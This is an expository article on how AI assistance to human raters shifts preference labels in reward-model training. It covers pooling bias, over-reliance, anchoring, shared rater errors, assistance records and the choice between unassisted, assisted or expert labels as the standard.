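# Treating AI-assisted and unassisted raters as separate label sources in reward-model training

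## What are assisted and unassisted raters, and how do their labels train a reward model?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number estimating how good people would find the response. Developers use reward models to train chatbots and other language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person called a rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Each pick is a label, and a reward model learns from many thousands of them.

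A rater may choose between two responses using only the prompt, the responses and some instructions. Some raters now also consult an AI system, the assistant, which may fetch sources, point out a flaw or propose an answer. A label is assisted if the rater saw the assistant's output before judging, and unassisted if the rater had no AI help. Unless someone has recorded which labels were assisted, the two kinds look the same in the reward model's training data.

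### From comparisons to scores

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the whole procedure to one task, summarising Reddit posts. Raters compared pairs of summaries, and the researchers released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. The researchers fitted a reward model to the comparisons, then trained a summarising model to produce text that the reward model scored highly. They could then have raters compare new summaries from the improved model and repeat the process.

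Raters disagree, so the fitting needs a model of probability. Even the researchers on this project agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which ties the chance of a preference to a difference in scores:

P(A preferred to B, given x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ),  where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are the two responses, and r(x, A) is the score that the reward model gives to A. The logistic function σ turns any difference d into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, because predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Stiennon and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, and they set it so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0.

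Training consists in adjusting the parameters of r to make the following loss small:

loss(r) = −E[ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) ]

Here y⁺ is the response the rater preferred, y⁻ is the one they rejected, log is the natural logarithm, and E is the average over all labels in the dataset. A label adds little to the loss if it agrees with a large score difference, and a lot if it contradicts one.

Suppose a share p of raters preferred response A to response B, and let d be A's score minus B's. The loss for this pair is −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d). Its slope is σ(d) − p, so it reaches its minimum where σ(d) = p. The best-fitting difference is therefore d = log(p / (1 − p)), the log-odds of the preference rate in the labels. A real reward model shares its parameters across many pairs, so it only approximates this value for each one.

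The scores then steer the training of the AI system. In the version that Stiennon and colleagues used, the system earns the reward

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[ π(y given x) / π₀(y given x) ]

where π is the probability that the system in training assigns to response y, π₀ is the probability under the model it started from, and β sets the price of moving away from that starting point. The penalty keeps the system from wandering off to outputs unlike any that the reward model saw in training.

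In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a family of reward models on 26 million preference pairs using only the Bradley–Terry objective, which they describe as still dominant among openly released reward models. Neither the formula nor the loss has a term for how a rater arrived at the choice.

### Forms of assistance, from least to most leading

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) argue in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that checking code or factual claims properly takes effort and expertise. If raters do not check carefully, the system they train may learn to give answers that look good but are systematically flawed. The proposed remedy is to help raters, which assumes that judging the help is easier than judging the answer. For instance, confirming a bug that someone has pointed out is easier than finding it.

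Some kinds of AI help push raters towards a verdict more strongly than others. To study this, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, showed separate groups of raters different parts of a fact-checking assistant's output. The raters judged whether single sentences were accurate rather than comparing responses, so the findings apply to preference labels only by analogy.

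The mildest help was a page of *search results* showing the assistant's queries, with links and snippets. *Selected evidence* added a numbered list of verbatim quotations from web pages, usually a couple of sentences each. Here the assistant chose what the rater read, but the rater still had to decide what the evidence showed.

A *critique* is a comment in ordinary language that points out a flaw. In one example from Saunders and colleagues, a summary described a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the story was set in a video game. A rater can check such a comment quickly. But when a rater is comparing two responses, a critique of only one biases the rater against that response. *Reasoning* is more detailed. Jain and colleagues' assistant split a sentence into its factual claims and explained whether the evidence supported each one. A rater who follows the explanation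 will usually reach the assistant's conclusion, even if the interface hides that conclusion.

A *suggested answer* gives the rater a conclusion outright, sometimes with a confidence figure. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), crowdworkers who saw a language model's suggested labels for a deliberately ambiguous task showed anchoring, a pull towards the first answer a person sees. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tried to reduce anchoring by offering up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale, and by withholding the model's confidence.

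A rater who is given a *prefilled answer* has to change it to disagree. In a second method that Shi and colleagues tested, the assistant split the task into subtasks and filled in those it was confident about. The rater could edit those answers and had to complete any remaining subtasks. On a set of questions about cultural knowledge, the assistant filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left nothing blank. Jain and colleagues tested neither critiques nor prefilled answers, so the place of these two methods in the ordering is based on how much of the verdict each one supplies, not on any measurement.

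In one preference comparison from Shi and colleagues, raters given the strongest forms of assistance chose differently from unassisted raters. A user asks whether studies have found bad effects of music on hormones. Both replies make the same four numbered points, but reply A closes by asking about a movie the user had seen, while reply B has a generic introduction and closing paragraph. All three unassisted raters chose A, as had the person in the original conversation. Three other raters saw candidate answers with rationales, including one that the question about a movie seemed out of place, and all three chose B. Another three received the form already filled in, including the entry for which option was better overall, and also chose B. If all nine labels are pooled, B wins six to three. The researchers picked this item because the two conditions split so cleanly, so it cannot show how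 often such splits occur. The raters also never saw the earlier conversation, which may well have mentioned the movie.

### Assisted labels and AI labels

An assisted label is still a human judgement, however strongly the help steers the rater. For an AI label, a model compares the two responses and its choice goes into the dataset without a human rater's involvement. Jain and colleagues therefore treated AI, unassisted humans and assisted humans as separate label sources in their statistical analysis.

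Other projects make only one distinction. Liu and colleagues separated "gold" labels, which people had verified, from "silver" labels, which language models had produced with guidance from the human-verified ones. The people verifying the gold labels could use search engines and leading language models, but they could not rely entirely on a model and had to make the final judgement themselves. For pairs with an objective answer, a model had often already marked batches of responses correct or incorrect. Liu and colleagues reasonably call all of this "human annotation", but the term covers labels produced in very different ways.

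The same project includes a rare comparison of how such labels affect a reward model. The same annotators labeled separate but similar batches of pairs under different conditions, and the researchers trained a reward model on each batch. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the average benchmark score by 0.4 points over the starting model. Adding guidelines written by a language model for each pair raised it by 1.1 points, and the full protocol, with search engines and language models, raised it by 3.2. The batches already differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the smallest gain may be noise, but the largest is unlikely to be. The full protocol combined several tools, so its gain cannot be credited to AI help alone. The researchers also did not test a reward model trained on both kinds of label and given the source of each.

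### What pooling does

Pooling means training on all the labels together as if they came from one source. A small invented example shows the effect. Assisted raters prefer response A to response B 70% of the time, unassisted raters prefer it 55% of the time, and 80% of the labels are assisted. The pooled preference rate is

0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.67

and the fitted score difference is log(0.67 / 0.33), or about 0.71. Unassisted labels alone would have given log(0.55 / 0.45), about 0.20. The reward model now holds A to be better by three and a half times the margin that unassisted raters would support.

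The result also depends on the mix, which is usually a matter of budget and scheduling:

| Share of labels assisted | Pooled preference for A | Fitted score difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55% | 0.20 |
| 20% | 58% | 0.32 |
| 50% | 62.5% | 0.51 |
| 80% | 67% | 0.71 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.85 |

If a team gives the assistant to more of its raters halfway through a project, its scores will change even though nobody's opinion of A or B has changed.

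The algebra comes from *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), which hypothesizes that stress or distress during the work might shift raters' preferences but does not measure any such shift. The equations require only two groups of labels with different preference rates, so they also apply to assisted and unassisted raters. If p₀ is the preference rate without the influence (here, AI assistance), δ is the shift it causes, and f is the share of labels it affects, the pooled rate is p₀ + fδ. In the example, that is 0.55 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.67.

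Collecting more data does not remove the shift, because a larger sample only estimates the same pooled rate of 67% more precisely. Correlation between raters is a separate problem. It doesn't change the average shift, but it reduces the information in the sample. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk work out a case with 1,000 raters in clusters of 200 and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, where the 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. Raters who have all read the same assistant output are an obvious candidate for such a cluster, though nobody has established what their correlation would be.

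Training the AI system can magnify the difference. At the idealised optimum that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk analyse, a change of Δr in the score difference multiplies the odds of the system producing A rather than B by e^(Δr/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the starting model (the β of the earlier formula). Pooling changed the score difference by 0.51, which multiplies the odds by about 1.7 when λ is 1 and by about 160 when λ is 0.1. Actual training stops short of this optimum, and the size of the effect in a working system has to be measured.

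Pooling is a problem because 0.71 describes neither group, and nobody can recover the two rates from it afterwards. This doesn't make 0.20 the right answer. If the assistant had found a real error in B that most people overlook, the assisted raters would be the better judges and 0.85 would be the better score.

### What an assistance record should hold

Recovering them requires an assistance record, which stores whether each label was assisted, how, and by which version of the assistant. Preference datasets seldom include one. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, the datasets open to outside analysis typically contain the prompt, the responses and the label, often a timestamp, and less reliably a rater identifier. Logs of how tasks reached raters are often missing.

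The first entry is the form of help, and someone has to enter "none" if there was no help. Shi and colleagues had ratings from before they built their platform that carried no assistance label, and the software counted them as unassisted. On one fact-checking dataset, this gave the unassisted side 7.26 answers per question, against roughly 3.15 for the assisted sides. The researchers graded each side by plurality vote, which is more accurate with larger panels, so unassisted raters came out ahead because there were more of them, and the apparent effect of assistance changed sign. A blank should therefore mean "unknown". Even an explicit "none" may be wrong, since raters may use AI tools without reporting it.

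The version of the assistant matters because "assisted by a language model" can refer to many different models. Liu and colleagues' annotators could use models from at least five developers over a project of about nine months. Shi and colleagues did record the model, but they used only Claude Sonnet for the candidate-answer method and only Gemini for the prefilled method, so they could not separate the effect of the method from that of the model.

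The record should also keep exactly what the rater saw, including the interface, because rerunning the model later may not reproduce its advice. It should keep the rater's answer as typed, too. In the same study, a program silently discarded 25.8% of the unassisted answers to the cultural questions and 0.08% of those from the prefilled form, because only the form forced raters to use the format the program expected.

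A separate entry should record whether the rater answered before seeing the model's output. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual annotation project, the researchers revealed the model's output only after annotators had made an initial judgement. This design yields both an unassisted and an assisted label from the same person on the same item, provided that the second label doesn't overwrite the first in the database.

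The last detail is how the item was assigned: at random, by difficulty, by the rater's choice or by some other rule. Shi and colleagues collected their conditions in separate studies, and their records do not establish that raters were assigned at random, so they present the differences between conditions as observational. Rules for choosing items can make comparisons just as misleading. Jain and colleagues gave assistance only on sentences where the AI had low confidence. Unassisted raters averaged 75.1% accuracy on the full set of sentences, and in a later round 69.3% on the 280 where the AI was least confident. Comparing assisted labels on these harder sentences with unassisted labels on the full set would therefore make assistance look less helpful than it was.

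With such a record, a developer can estimate separate error rates for assisted and unassisted raters. The developer can also give the record to the reward model as an input, so that the model learns how preferences differ with and without help. If the target is unassisted judgement, the developer can give assisted labels less weight or correct them by the measured gap between assisted and unassisted labels. The developer can also audit the assisted labels by keeping some unassisted labels out of training and periodically checking whether the assisted ones have moved away from them.

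## How do labels made with AI help differ from labels made without it?

AI help can change labels in three ways. It can make raters more accurate or less accurate. It can pull their answers towards the assistant's, and may do so even on questions with no correct answer. It can also cause raters who read the same output to make the same mistake, so that extra labels for an item correct fewer errors. Most researchers have measured the first effect, and an accuracy figure for individual raters can hide the other two.

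In nearly all the experiments, raters checked facts, looked for flaws in summaries, sorted customers' questions or tagged conversations by topic. They did not compare two responses, so the findings apply to preference labels only by analogy. The exception is the Skywork-Reward-V2 project, whose annotators compared responses and whose labels were used to train reward models.

### Accuracy with and without help

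In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI asked labelers to find flaws in summaries. Those who could see a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than those who could not. They also found flaws that people had planted to mislead the reader 50% more often. Most of the flaws they reported came directly from the model. They took about as many from it as unassisted labelers found in total, and so found only about half as many on their own, perhaps because the model had already listed the obvious ones. Reporting more flaws is weak evidence of better judgement, because labelers who see criticisms of a good summary may report more flaws in that too.

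Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured accuracy directly. They took 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to real users. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the majority verdict served as the correct answer. For the AI assistant, the researchers trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to search the web, select quotations, reason about each claim and give a verdict. They ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and kept the most common verdict. They used the share of runs that agreed with this verdict as the assistant's confidence.

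Working alone, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual crowdworkers 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of crowdworkers was right 71.3% of the time. It makes sense to have people label these sentences, and the main experiment tested whether the AI could still help them do so despite its lower accuracy.

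The researchers divided a pool of crowdworkers into ten separate groups. One group worked without help, eight saw different parts of the assistant's output, and the last saw a "debate", meaning two full outputs with arguments for opposite verdicts. Each group had about 72 people, and each person rated about 36 sentences.

Search results with selected quotations were the only form of help that clearly raised accuracy on the 280 sentences. Raters who saw them were right 73.3% of the time, against 67.3% for unassisted raters. (A figure caption gives the unassisted rate as 69.3%, but the appendix consistently gives 67.3%, and only 67.3% matches the breakdown in the next table.) Raters were right 68.7% of the time with search results but without the selected quotations, 64.9% with the debate, and 69.8% with the evidence, reasoning and judgements together. None of these three rates differed reliably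 from the unassisted rate.

The six-point gain from evidence is uncertain. Its p-value was 0.023, but it was one of nine comparisons with the same unassisted group. A Bonferroni correction, which lowers the significance threshold to account for the number of tests, would require a p-value below 0.006. In a follow-up, 264 people with the same kind of help reached 75.1% accuracy. That is reassuring, but the follow-up had no unassisted group and let people who had already done the task take part again.

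### When the assistant is wrong

Over-reliance means following the assistant when it is wrong, on items the rater would have judged better alone. Measuring it requires unassisted ratings of the same items, because assistants tend to make mistakes on questions that people also find hard. Jain and colleagues had such ratings and divided the 280 sentences by whether the assistant's final verdict was correct.

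| What raters saw | Accuracy when the assistant was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Accuracy on all 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and judgements | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% figure follows from the others in its row. The assistant was right on 60.5% of the sentences, so accuracy on the rest must be (69.8 − 0.605 × 86) / 0.395, or about 45%. The coefficient in the paper's regression implies a similar value, about 43%.

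Raters shown only the evidence did better when the assistant was right and no worse when it was wrong. The small rise from 61.5% to 64.0% may be chance. The full output helped more when the assistant was right, raising accuracy by nearly 15 points, but accuracy fell by about 16 points when it was wrong. Weighted by how often each case occurred, the gain is worth 8.9 points and the loss 6.5, for a net improvement of about 2.4. Overall accuracy shows only this small improvement and hides the drop on the two fifths of labels where the assistant was wrong.

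The balance also depends on how often the assistant is right. If the gains and losses per sentence stayed the same, this display would do more harm than good when the assistant was right on less than about 53% of items. Above that rate it would help, possibly a great deal on easy material. Jain and colleagues found that assisted raters beat unassisted ones across the full set of sentences, where the assistant was usually right, but that the assistant alone beat both.

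Other displays fell between these two. Showing a verdict with a confidence figure caused over-reliance even without reasons. A wrong verdict shown alone also seemed to lower accuracy, though the drop was not quite large enough to rule out chance. The debate did not help when the assistant's main verdict was right or hurt when it was wrong. It showed twice as much text as any other condition, and raters may have ignored it.

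Warnings and a bonus did not solve the problem. The researchers warned raters in both the instructions and the interface that the assistant made mistakes. In a further experiment, they offered a bonus equal to an hour's pay to anyone who reached 80% accuracy. Unassisted raters' accuracy on the sentences that the assistant got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%. Raters who saw the assistant's reasoning and judgements stayed far below that level, and the gap between the two groups was, if anything, wider than before.

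Jain and colleagues point out a weakness in this measure. They sorted sentences by the final verdict alone, but an assistant can find sound evidence and then misread it. The quotations may often have been good even where the verdict was wrong, which would explain why evidence did no harm on those sentences.

People may also be more likely to accept an assistant's mistakes when the assistant is more accurate overall. In *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling*, Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues (2021) asked 54 crowdworkers to sort telephone customers' questions into 21 categories. Nineteen worked without AI help. The others saw the five categories that a simple model ranked as most likely, with a bar showing the probability of each, and could open the full list. Eighteen of them used a model trained on only 21 labelled examples, whose top suggestion was right 44% of the time. The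 other 17 used a model trained on 221 examples, whose top suggestion was right 59% of the time.

Workers' accuracy was 72% without help, 79% with the weak model and 78% with the strong one. Only the difference between the weak model and no help was statistically significant. When the top suggestion was wrong, workers chose it 11% of the time with the weak model and 26% of the time with the strong one. The gap is smaller in the finished data because the strong model was wrong less often. Errors that matched the top suggestion made up about 6% of all labels in the weak-model group and 11% in the strong-model group, which is about 30% of the weak-model group's errors and half of the strong-model group's.

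Desmond and colleagues concluded that their workers did not over-rely on the models, noting that workers accepted the better model's top suggestion in 64% of cases and the weaker model's in 45%. This shows that people had a sense of each model's general quality, but not that they could tell which suggestions were wrong, and the 26% figure suggests that they often could not. The researchers suspect that the weak model made its users wary because it was often very confident and wrong. With fewer than 20 people in each group, and no separate figures for how unassisted workers did on the same questions, the study cannot settle whether workers over-relied on the models.

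### Practised raters

Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of crowdworkers, who by then had more experience of fact-checking, some of it from other teams' projects. This round had four conditions, averaging 471 people each. Unassisted accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%, and evidence now gave no measurable benefit. Raters who saw everything, including the judgements and the confidence figure, were right 70.0% of the time, significantly less often than raters with no help.

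A plausible reason for the change is that skilled raters already get many of the items that the assistant gets right, so the assistant can add less, while its wrong verdicts can still mislead them. But the experiment did not isolate the effect of practice. It had no group of newcomers working at the same time, people could take part in more than one condition, and those who stayed in the pool may have been better raters from the beginning.

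Whatever the cause, a developer who tested the assistant in the earlier round would have concluded that evidence improves labels and that the full output does no overall harm. Neither conclusion held in the later round, which is a reason to keep comparing assisted labels with fresh unassisted ones throughout a project.

### The pull towards the assistant's answer

When a task has no answer key, AI help can change labels a great deal, but no one can tell whether it improved them. Hope Schroeder, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara studied such a task in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about health and vaccination. For each excerpt, five annotators chose which of 20 labels applied, such as "Family & Friends" as a motive for getting vaccinated.

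One group of annotators worked without suggestions. A second saw GPT-4's labels listed below the excerpt, and a third saw the same list with a note that it came from AI. A fourth saw GPT-4's choices already highlighted in the interface. The researchers then calculated what share of GPT-4's labels had also been applied by the annotators, using stricter and looser requirements for agreement among the five annotators.

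| Annotators who had to apply the label | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of presenting the suggestions. Highlighting had the strongest effect on unanimity and produced the 38% in the bottom row. Telling people that the list came from AI did not stop them from following it.

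Seeing GPT-4's list changed the labels enough that someone using them to plan a health campaign would reach different conclusions. Unassisted annotators found only four excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, which made this the rarest personal motive in the codebook. Annotators who saw the list found 19, which tied this motive with the second most common one.

Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions may have learned something from them. They reported a better understanding of the task and more confidence in their answers, but they failed built-in comprehension questions about as often as unassisted annotators did. They also took longer, averaging between 66 and 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 for unassisted annotators, though part of the difference may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

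The researchers then used the labels to grade the models that had made the suggestions. They calculated F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels it finds. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 when graded against the unassisted majority and 0.79 when graded against annotators who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1, an openly released model, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison using its own suggestions. For one label, about health education, GPT-4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.76. All of these increases came from the change in the labels used for grading, since the models' answers stayed the same.

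A reward model could acquire the same bias, although nobody has tested this. Suppose the raters' assistant and the chatbot in training come from the same underlying model. Raters who lean towards the assistant's view will tend to prefer the kinds of response this model favours, which the chatbot is likely to produce. The reward model would then give the chatbot high scores partly because of the help the raters received. If the developer used the same assistant to collect test labels, the test would confirm the high scores.

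### Errors that raters share

Developers often collect several labels for an item and take the majority, on the assumption that one rater's slip will not be another's. Suppose each of three raters is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

If all three raters instead make the same errors because they rely on the same assistant, the majority is right 70% of the time and the second and third labels add no information. Each rater's accuracy is the same in both cases, so measuring it cannot distinguish them.

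Jain and colleagues did not test for shared errors, but their figures from the later round allow a rough check. They combined the AI's verdicts on the 1,638 sentences where it was more confident with a majority vote of raters on the other 280. The combined labels were 90.3% accurate with unassisted raters and 88.9% accurate with raters who had seen the AI's full output and confidence. The AI's verdicts were the same in both cases and about 92.4% accurate, so the unassisted vote must have been right on about 78% of the 280 sentences and the assisted vote on about 69%.

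Individual raters in these groups were right 74.1% and 70.0% of the time. Voting therefore added about four points to the accuracy of unassisted raters and nothing to that of raters who had seen the assistant's verdict. It also added about four points for raters who saw only evidence. This is the pattern to expect if seeing the same verdict leads raters to make the same errors, while seeing the same quotations mostly does not. However, the pattern rests on fewer than four ratings per sentence, and the difference between raters who saw the full output and those who had no help comes down to some 15 sentences, so it needs a proper test on the raw data.

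Shared errors also make agreement between raters a weaker sign that labels are reliable, though many projects treat it as one. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara warn that agreement will go up whenever several people see the same suggestions, whether or not the suggestions are right. Methods for combining labels can allow for this if they are given a record of which raters saw the same output.

Giving each rater a different assistant may help less than hoped, because different models can share a view that people do not, which could lead both raters to the same mistake. Llama had an F1 score of 0.62 when measured against GPT-4's labels, while both models scored only 0.44 to 0.47 against the labels of unassisted annotators.

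### What reaches the reward model

The experiments described so far examined only the labels. Liu and colleagues also trained reward models on human labels made under three conditions. The full protocol, which combined several tools, produced the largest gain.

The full protocol required annotators to use a search engine for factual claims and to have a language model run any code. It also let them consult leading chatbots on other points and set detailed rules for each type of task. Any of these could account for its 2.1-point lead over the middle condition, in which annotators had written guidance but no tools. The middle condition also involved AI help, since a language model had written both the guidelines and the list of qualities a good response should have. The same annotators worked in all three conditions, and if they did them in the order given, practice would have favoured the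 last one.

One of the project's benchmarks, RMB, takes its preferences from GPT-4 ratings that people then checked. A reward model trained on labels from people who consulted similar models might do well on RMB partly because both sets of labels share biases. This concern is much smaller for the benchmarks in the set that use mathematics or coding problems with known answers.

Liu and colleagues also compared labels directly by having people relabel pairs from the project's trusted "gold" set without language-model tools. These people matched the gold label on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones, while a process that combined language models with human checking matched it on 87% and 77%. The researchers interpret the gap as a shortfall in unaided human work, particularly on objective questions. They may be right, but the gold labels came from people who were allowed to use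 the tools, so matching them partly measures similarity to assisted judgement. Interpreting the comparison also requires knowing how often two unassisted people would agree with each other, since even careful raters often disagree.

A cleaner experiment would be fairly cheap. Annotators would all judge the same pairs with the same guidelines and search engine, and a random half would also have a language model. The researchers would train one reward model on each set of labels and test both on preferences collected without AI help and on problems with known answers. Liu and colleagues put the cost of a labelled pair at $0.10 to $0.70, so labelling 10,000 pairs under each condition would cost $2,000 to $14,000 in total, excluding the cost of training the reward models.

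Until someone tests it directly, the case for separating label sources rests mainly on the labels themselves, and "assisted" seems too broad a category to treat as one source. On the same 280 sentences, the accuracy of assisted raters ranged from 64.9% when they saw a debate to 75.1% when a more experienced group saw evidence. Where the assistant was wrong, their accuracy ranged from about 45% to 64% within a single round. A single error rate for all assisted labels would average over these differences, and it would shift whenever the developer changed the display, updated the model or kept the same raters for another few months. The assistance record should therefore include the rater's experience too. It is harder to record whether the assistant was right, because most preference comparisons have no answer key.

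## Which labels should count as the standard?

Suppose again that 70% of assisted raters and 55% of unassisted raters prefer response A to response B. Let t be the rate that the reward model ought to learn, and call each group's distance from t its bias. The difference between the two biases is

(0.70 − t) − (0.55 − t) = 0.15

for every value of t, so the gap between the groups cannot reveal what t is. If t is 0.55, the assisted rate is 15 points too high. If t is 0.70, the unassisted rate is 15 points too low. If t is 0.50, both groups lean too far towards A. A developer who wants to correct the labels must first say what the correction is aiming at.

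The three main candidates are people's judgments without AI help, their judgments with it, and answers that experts or a direct check (such as running the code) can establish. Which is suitable depends on the question the rater is answering.

### Questions of fact and questions of taste

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. Under *extension*, raters try to choose as the system's designers would, and the designers can overrule them. Under *evidence*, raters inform the designers about something outside the designers' own preferences, either a fact or the views of a community. Under *authority*, raters form a representative group with some standing to decide, and the designers have reason to comply even when they disagree.

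Coyne finds all three in published projects. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, an early system trained with RLHF, to their own preferences. They also used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cut-off for choosing annotators. Researchers at Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

Coyne does not discuss raters who have an AI assistant. The questions and roles in the table are Coyne's, and the last column is an inference from them about these raters.

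| Question | Role of the rater | What AI help would do |
|---|---|---|
| Is this medication dosage correct? | Evidence about a fact | Improves the labels if it makes raters right more often |
| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | Evidence about a community's views | Distorts the sample if it shifts raters away from what the community thinks |
| Should a chatbot say who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? | Authority | Can inform the group, but undermines its standing if it steers the decision |
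| Should a chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Mainly extension | Improves the labels if it conveys the designers' policy accurately |

The dosage question has an answer that does not depend on the rater, so a developer can count errors with and without help. On the question about offensive words, the developer is partly trying to measure the raters' own views. An assistant that changes those views changes what the developer is measuring, and no answer key can show whether the change was an improvement. Coyne advises against using gold labels or agreement between raters to validate such judgements, because raters should disagree when their community does.

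Many preference comparisons mix factual and subjective judgements. One reply may get a date wrong and still be the kinder answer to a worried user. Coyne recommends splitting such comparisons into separate dimensions and collecting labels for each in the way that suits it. Someone must then decide how much a wrong date counts against a kind tone, and Coyne concedes that this raises the same question of whose judgement to use. Liu and colleagues used a coarser split, sorting whole pairs into objective and subjective, and still found some that they called "inherently ill-defined".

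### Unassisted judgement

Unassisted labels are free of the assistant's influence, so they are the natural reference for measuring it. But people working alone miss errors, as the experiments with critiques showed. Their labels are also less settled than the phrase "what people really think" implies.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that raters often have no opinion on what they are asked to rate, or form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. In PRISM, a public dataset of ratings of chatbot replies, one person scored the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate the harmfulness of requests, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it.

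These are extreme cases. Across three pairs of equivalent requests in PluriHarms, the same person's two ratings fell within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. The inconsistency still matters, because the less consistent half of the annotators rated requests as 13 points less harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of that 13-point gap may be a ceiling effect, since a person who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Even so, a developer who adopts unassisted judgement as the standard still has to specify whose judgement to use and what instructions to give the raters.

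In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people compare pairs of AI responses and explain their choices. On 200 trials, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and they failed to report the swap 91% of the time. One participant chose a reply that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus, then praised the accuracy of the swapped-in reply, which said that Lucifer was a planet. Wu concludes that asking raters for their preferences shapes the preferences they report. The experiment shows more directly that people lose track of a choice between two unfamiliar texts, and their original choices may have been sincere. It is more troubling for anyone who relies on single labels that participants agreed with the existing labels in a widely used preference dataset only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

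### Assisted judgement

The case for assisted judgement is that people judge better when they know more. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) reviews research in which people rely on obvious qualities such as fluency when they evaluate quickly, but consider consequences and new information when they evaluate later. If an assistant points out a consequence early, the rater's label might be closer to the judgement they would reach later.

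This argument also applies to questions of value. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes conversations with a language model that help people work out and express their values, on the view that preferences form through reflection. If so, a rater's unassisted first reaction is only an early version of their preference.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) offers a target that fits this view, reflective endorsement. This is how far a person still supports a course of events when judging it by the preferences they hold at some later time T. The answer can change with the choice of T. The test is also circular if an assistant has changed the person's preferences by time T, because the person will judge that change by the new preferences and may well approve. Later approval therefore cannot distinguish a rater who learned something from one whom the assistant steered.

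*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) gives a small example from academic peer review. Four people rated a conference submission after reading the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, where the original reviewers had given 3, 6, 6 and 8. The average fell by only half a point, but the spread shrank from five points to one. The ratings don't show whether the critique settled real disagreements by supplying evidence or directed everyone to the same few issues.

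An assistant can also change how raters interpret the question. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara suggest that GPT-4's concept of "health education" may have differed from the crowdworkers', and that people who saw its suggestions moved towards that concept. A researcher would need a reason to think GPT-4's concept was more correct to prefer the assisted labels, which Schroeder and colleagues say is hard to establish on subjective tasks.

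One partial check is to give different raters different assistants. If verdicts vary with the assistant, steering is the likelier explanation. If verdicts agree across assistants, the case for learning is stronger but still incomplete, because language models share some biases.

### Experts and verifiable answers

Researchers who test AI assistance often treat expert judgement as the standard. In a design called sandwiching, non-experts use AI help to supervise a model, and experts judge how well they did. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) brings in the experts only at the end of each cycle, so that their knowledge cannot influence the work being tested. The assistance has worked if the non-experts come close to the expert standard.

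This is persuasive where expertise gives access to the answer, but less so where the goal belongs to someone else. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) uses the same design for people who want software but cannot fully specify it. An expert can tell whether a requirements document is complete and workable, but success is measured by how well the document reflects what the user wanted, and that information still has to come from the user.

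Expert labels are also not always available. Jain and colleagues tested single factual sentences rather than whole responses because high-quality reference labels were easier to collect for single sentences. They note that there may be no good way to get such labels for moral reasoning, and that labels on other subjects will become harder to collect as AI systems approach or pass expert ability.

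### Are humans right by definition about human values?

Jain and colleagues expect AI raters to surpass people on many tasks, but argue that human preferences define a set of questions on which humans are "definitionally more accurate" than AI. If they are right, human input on those questions won't become redundant, however much AI improves.

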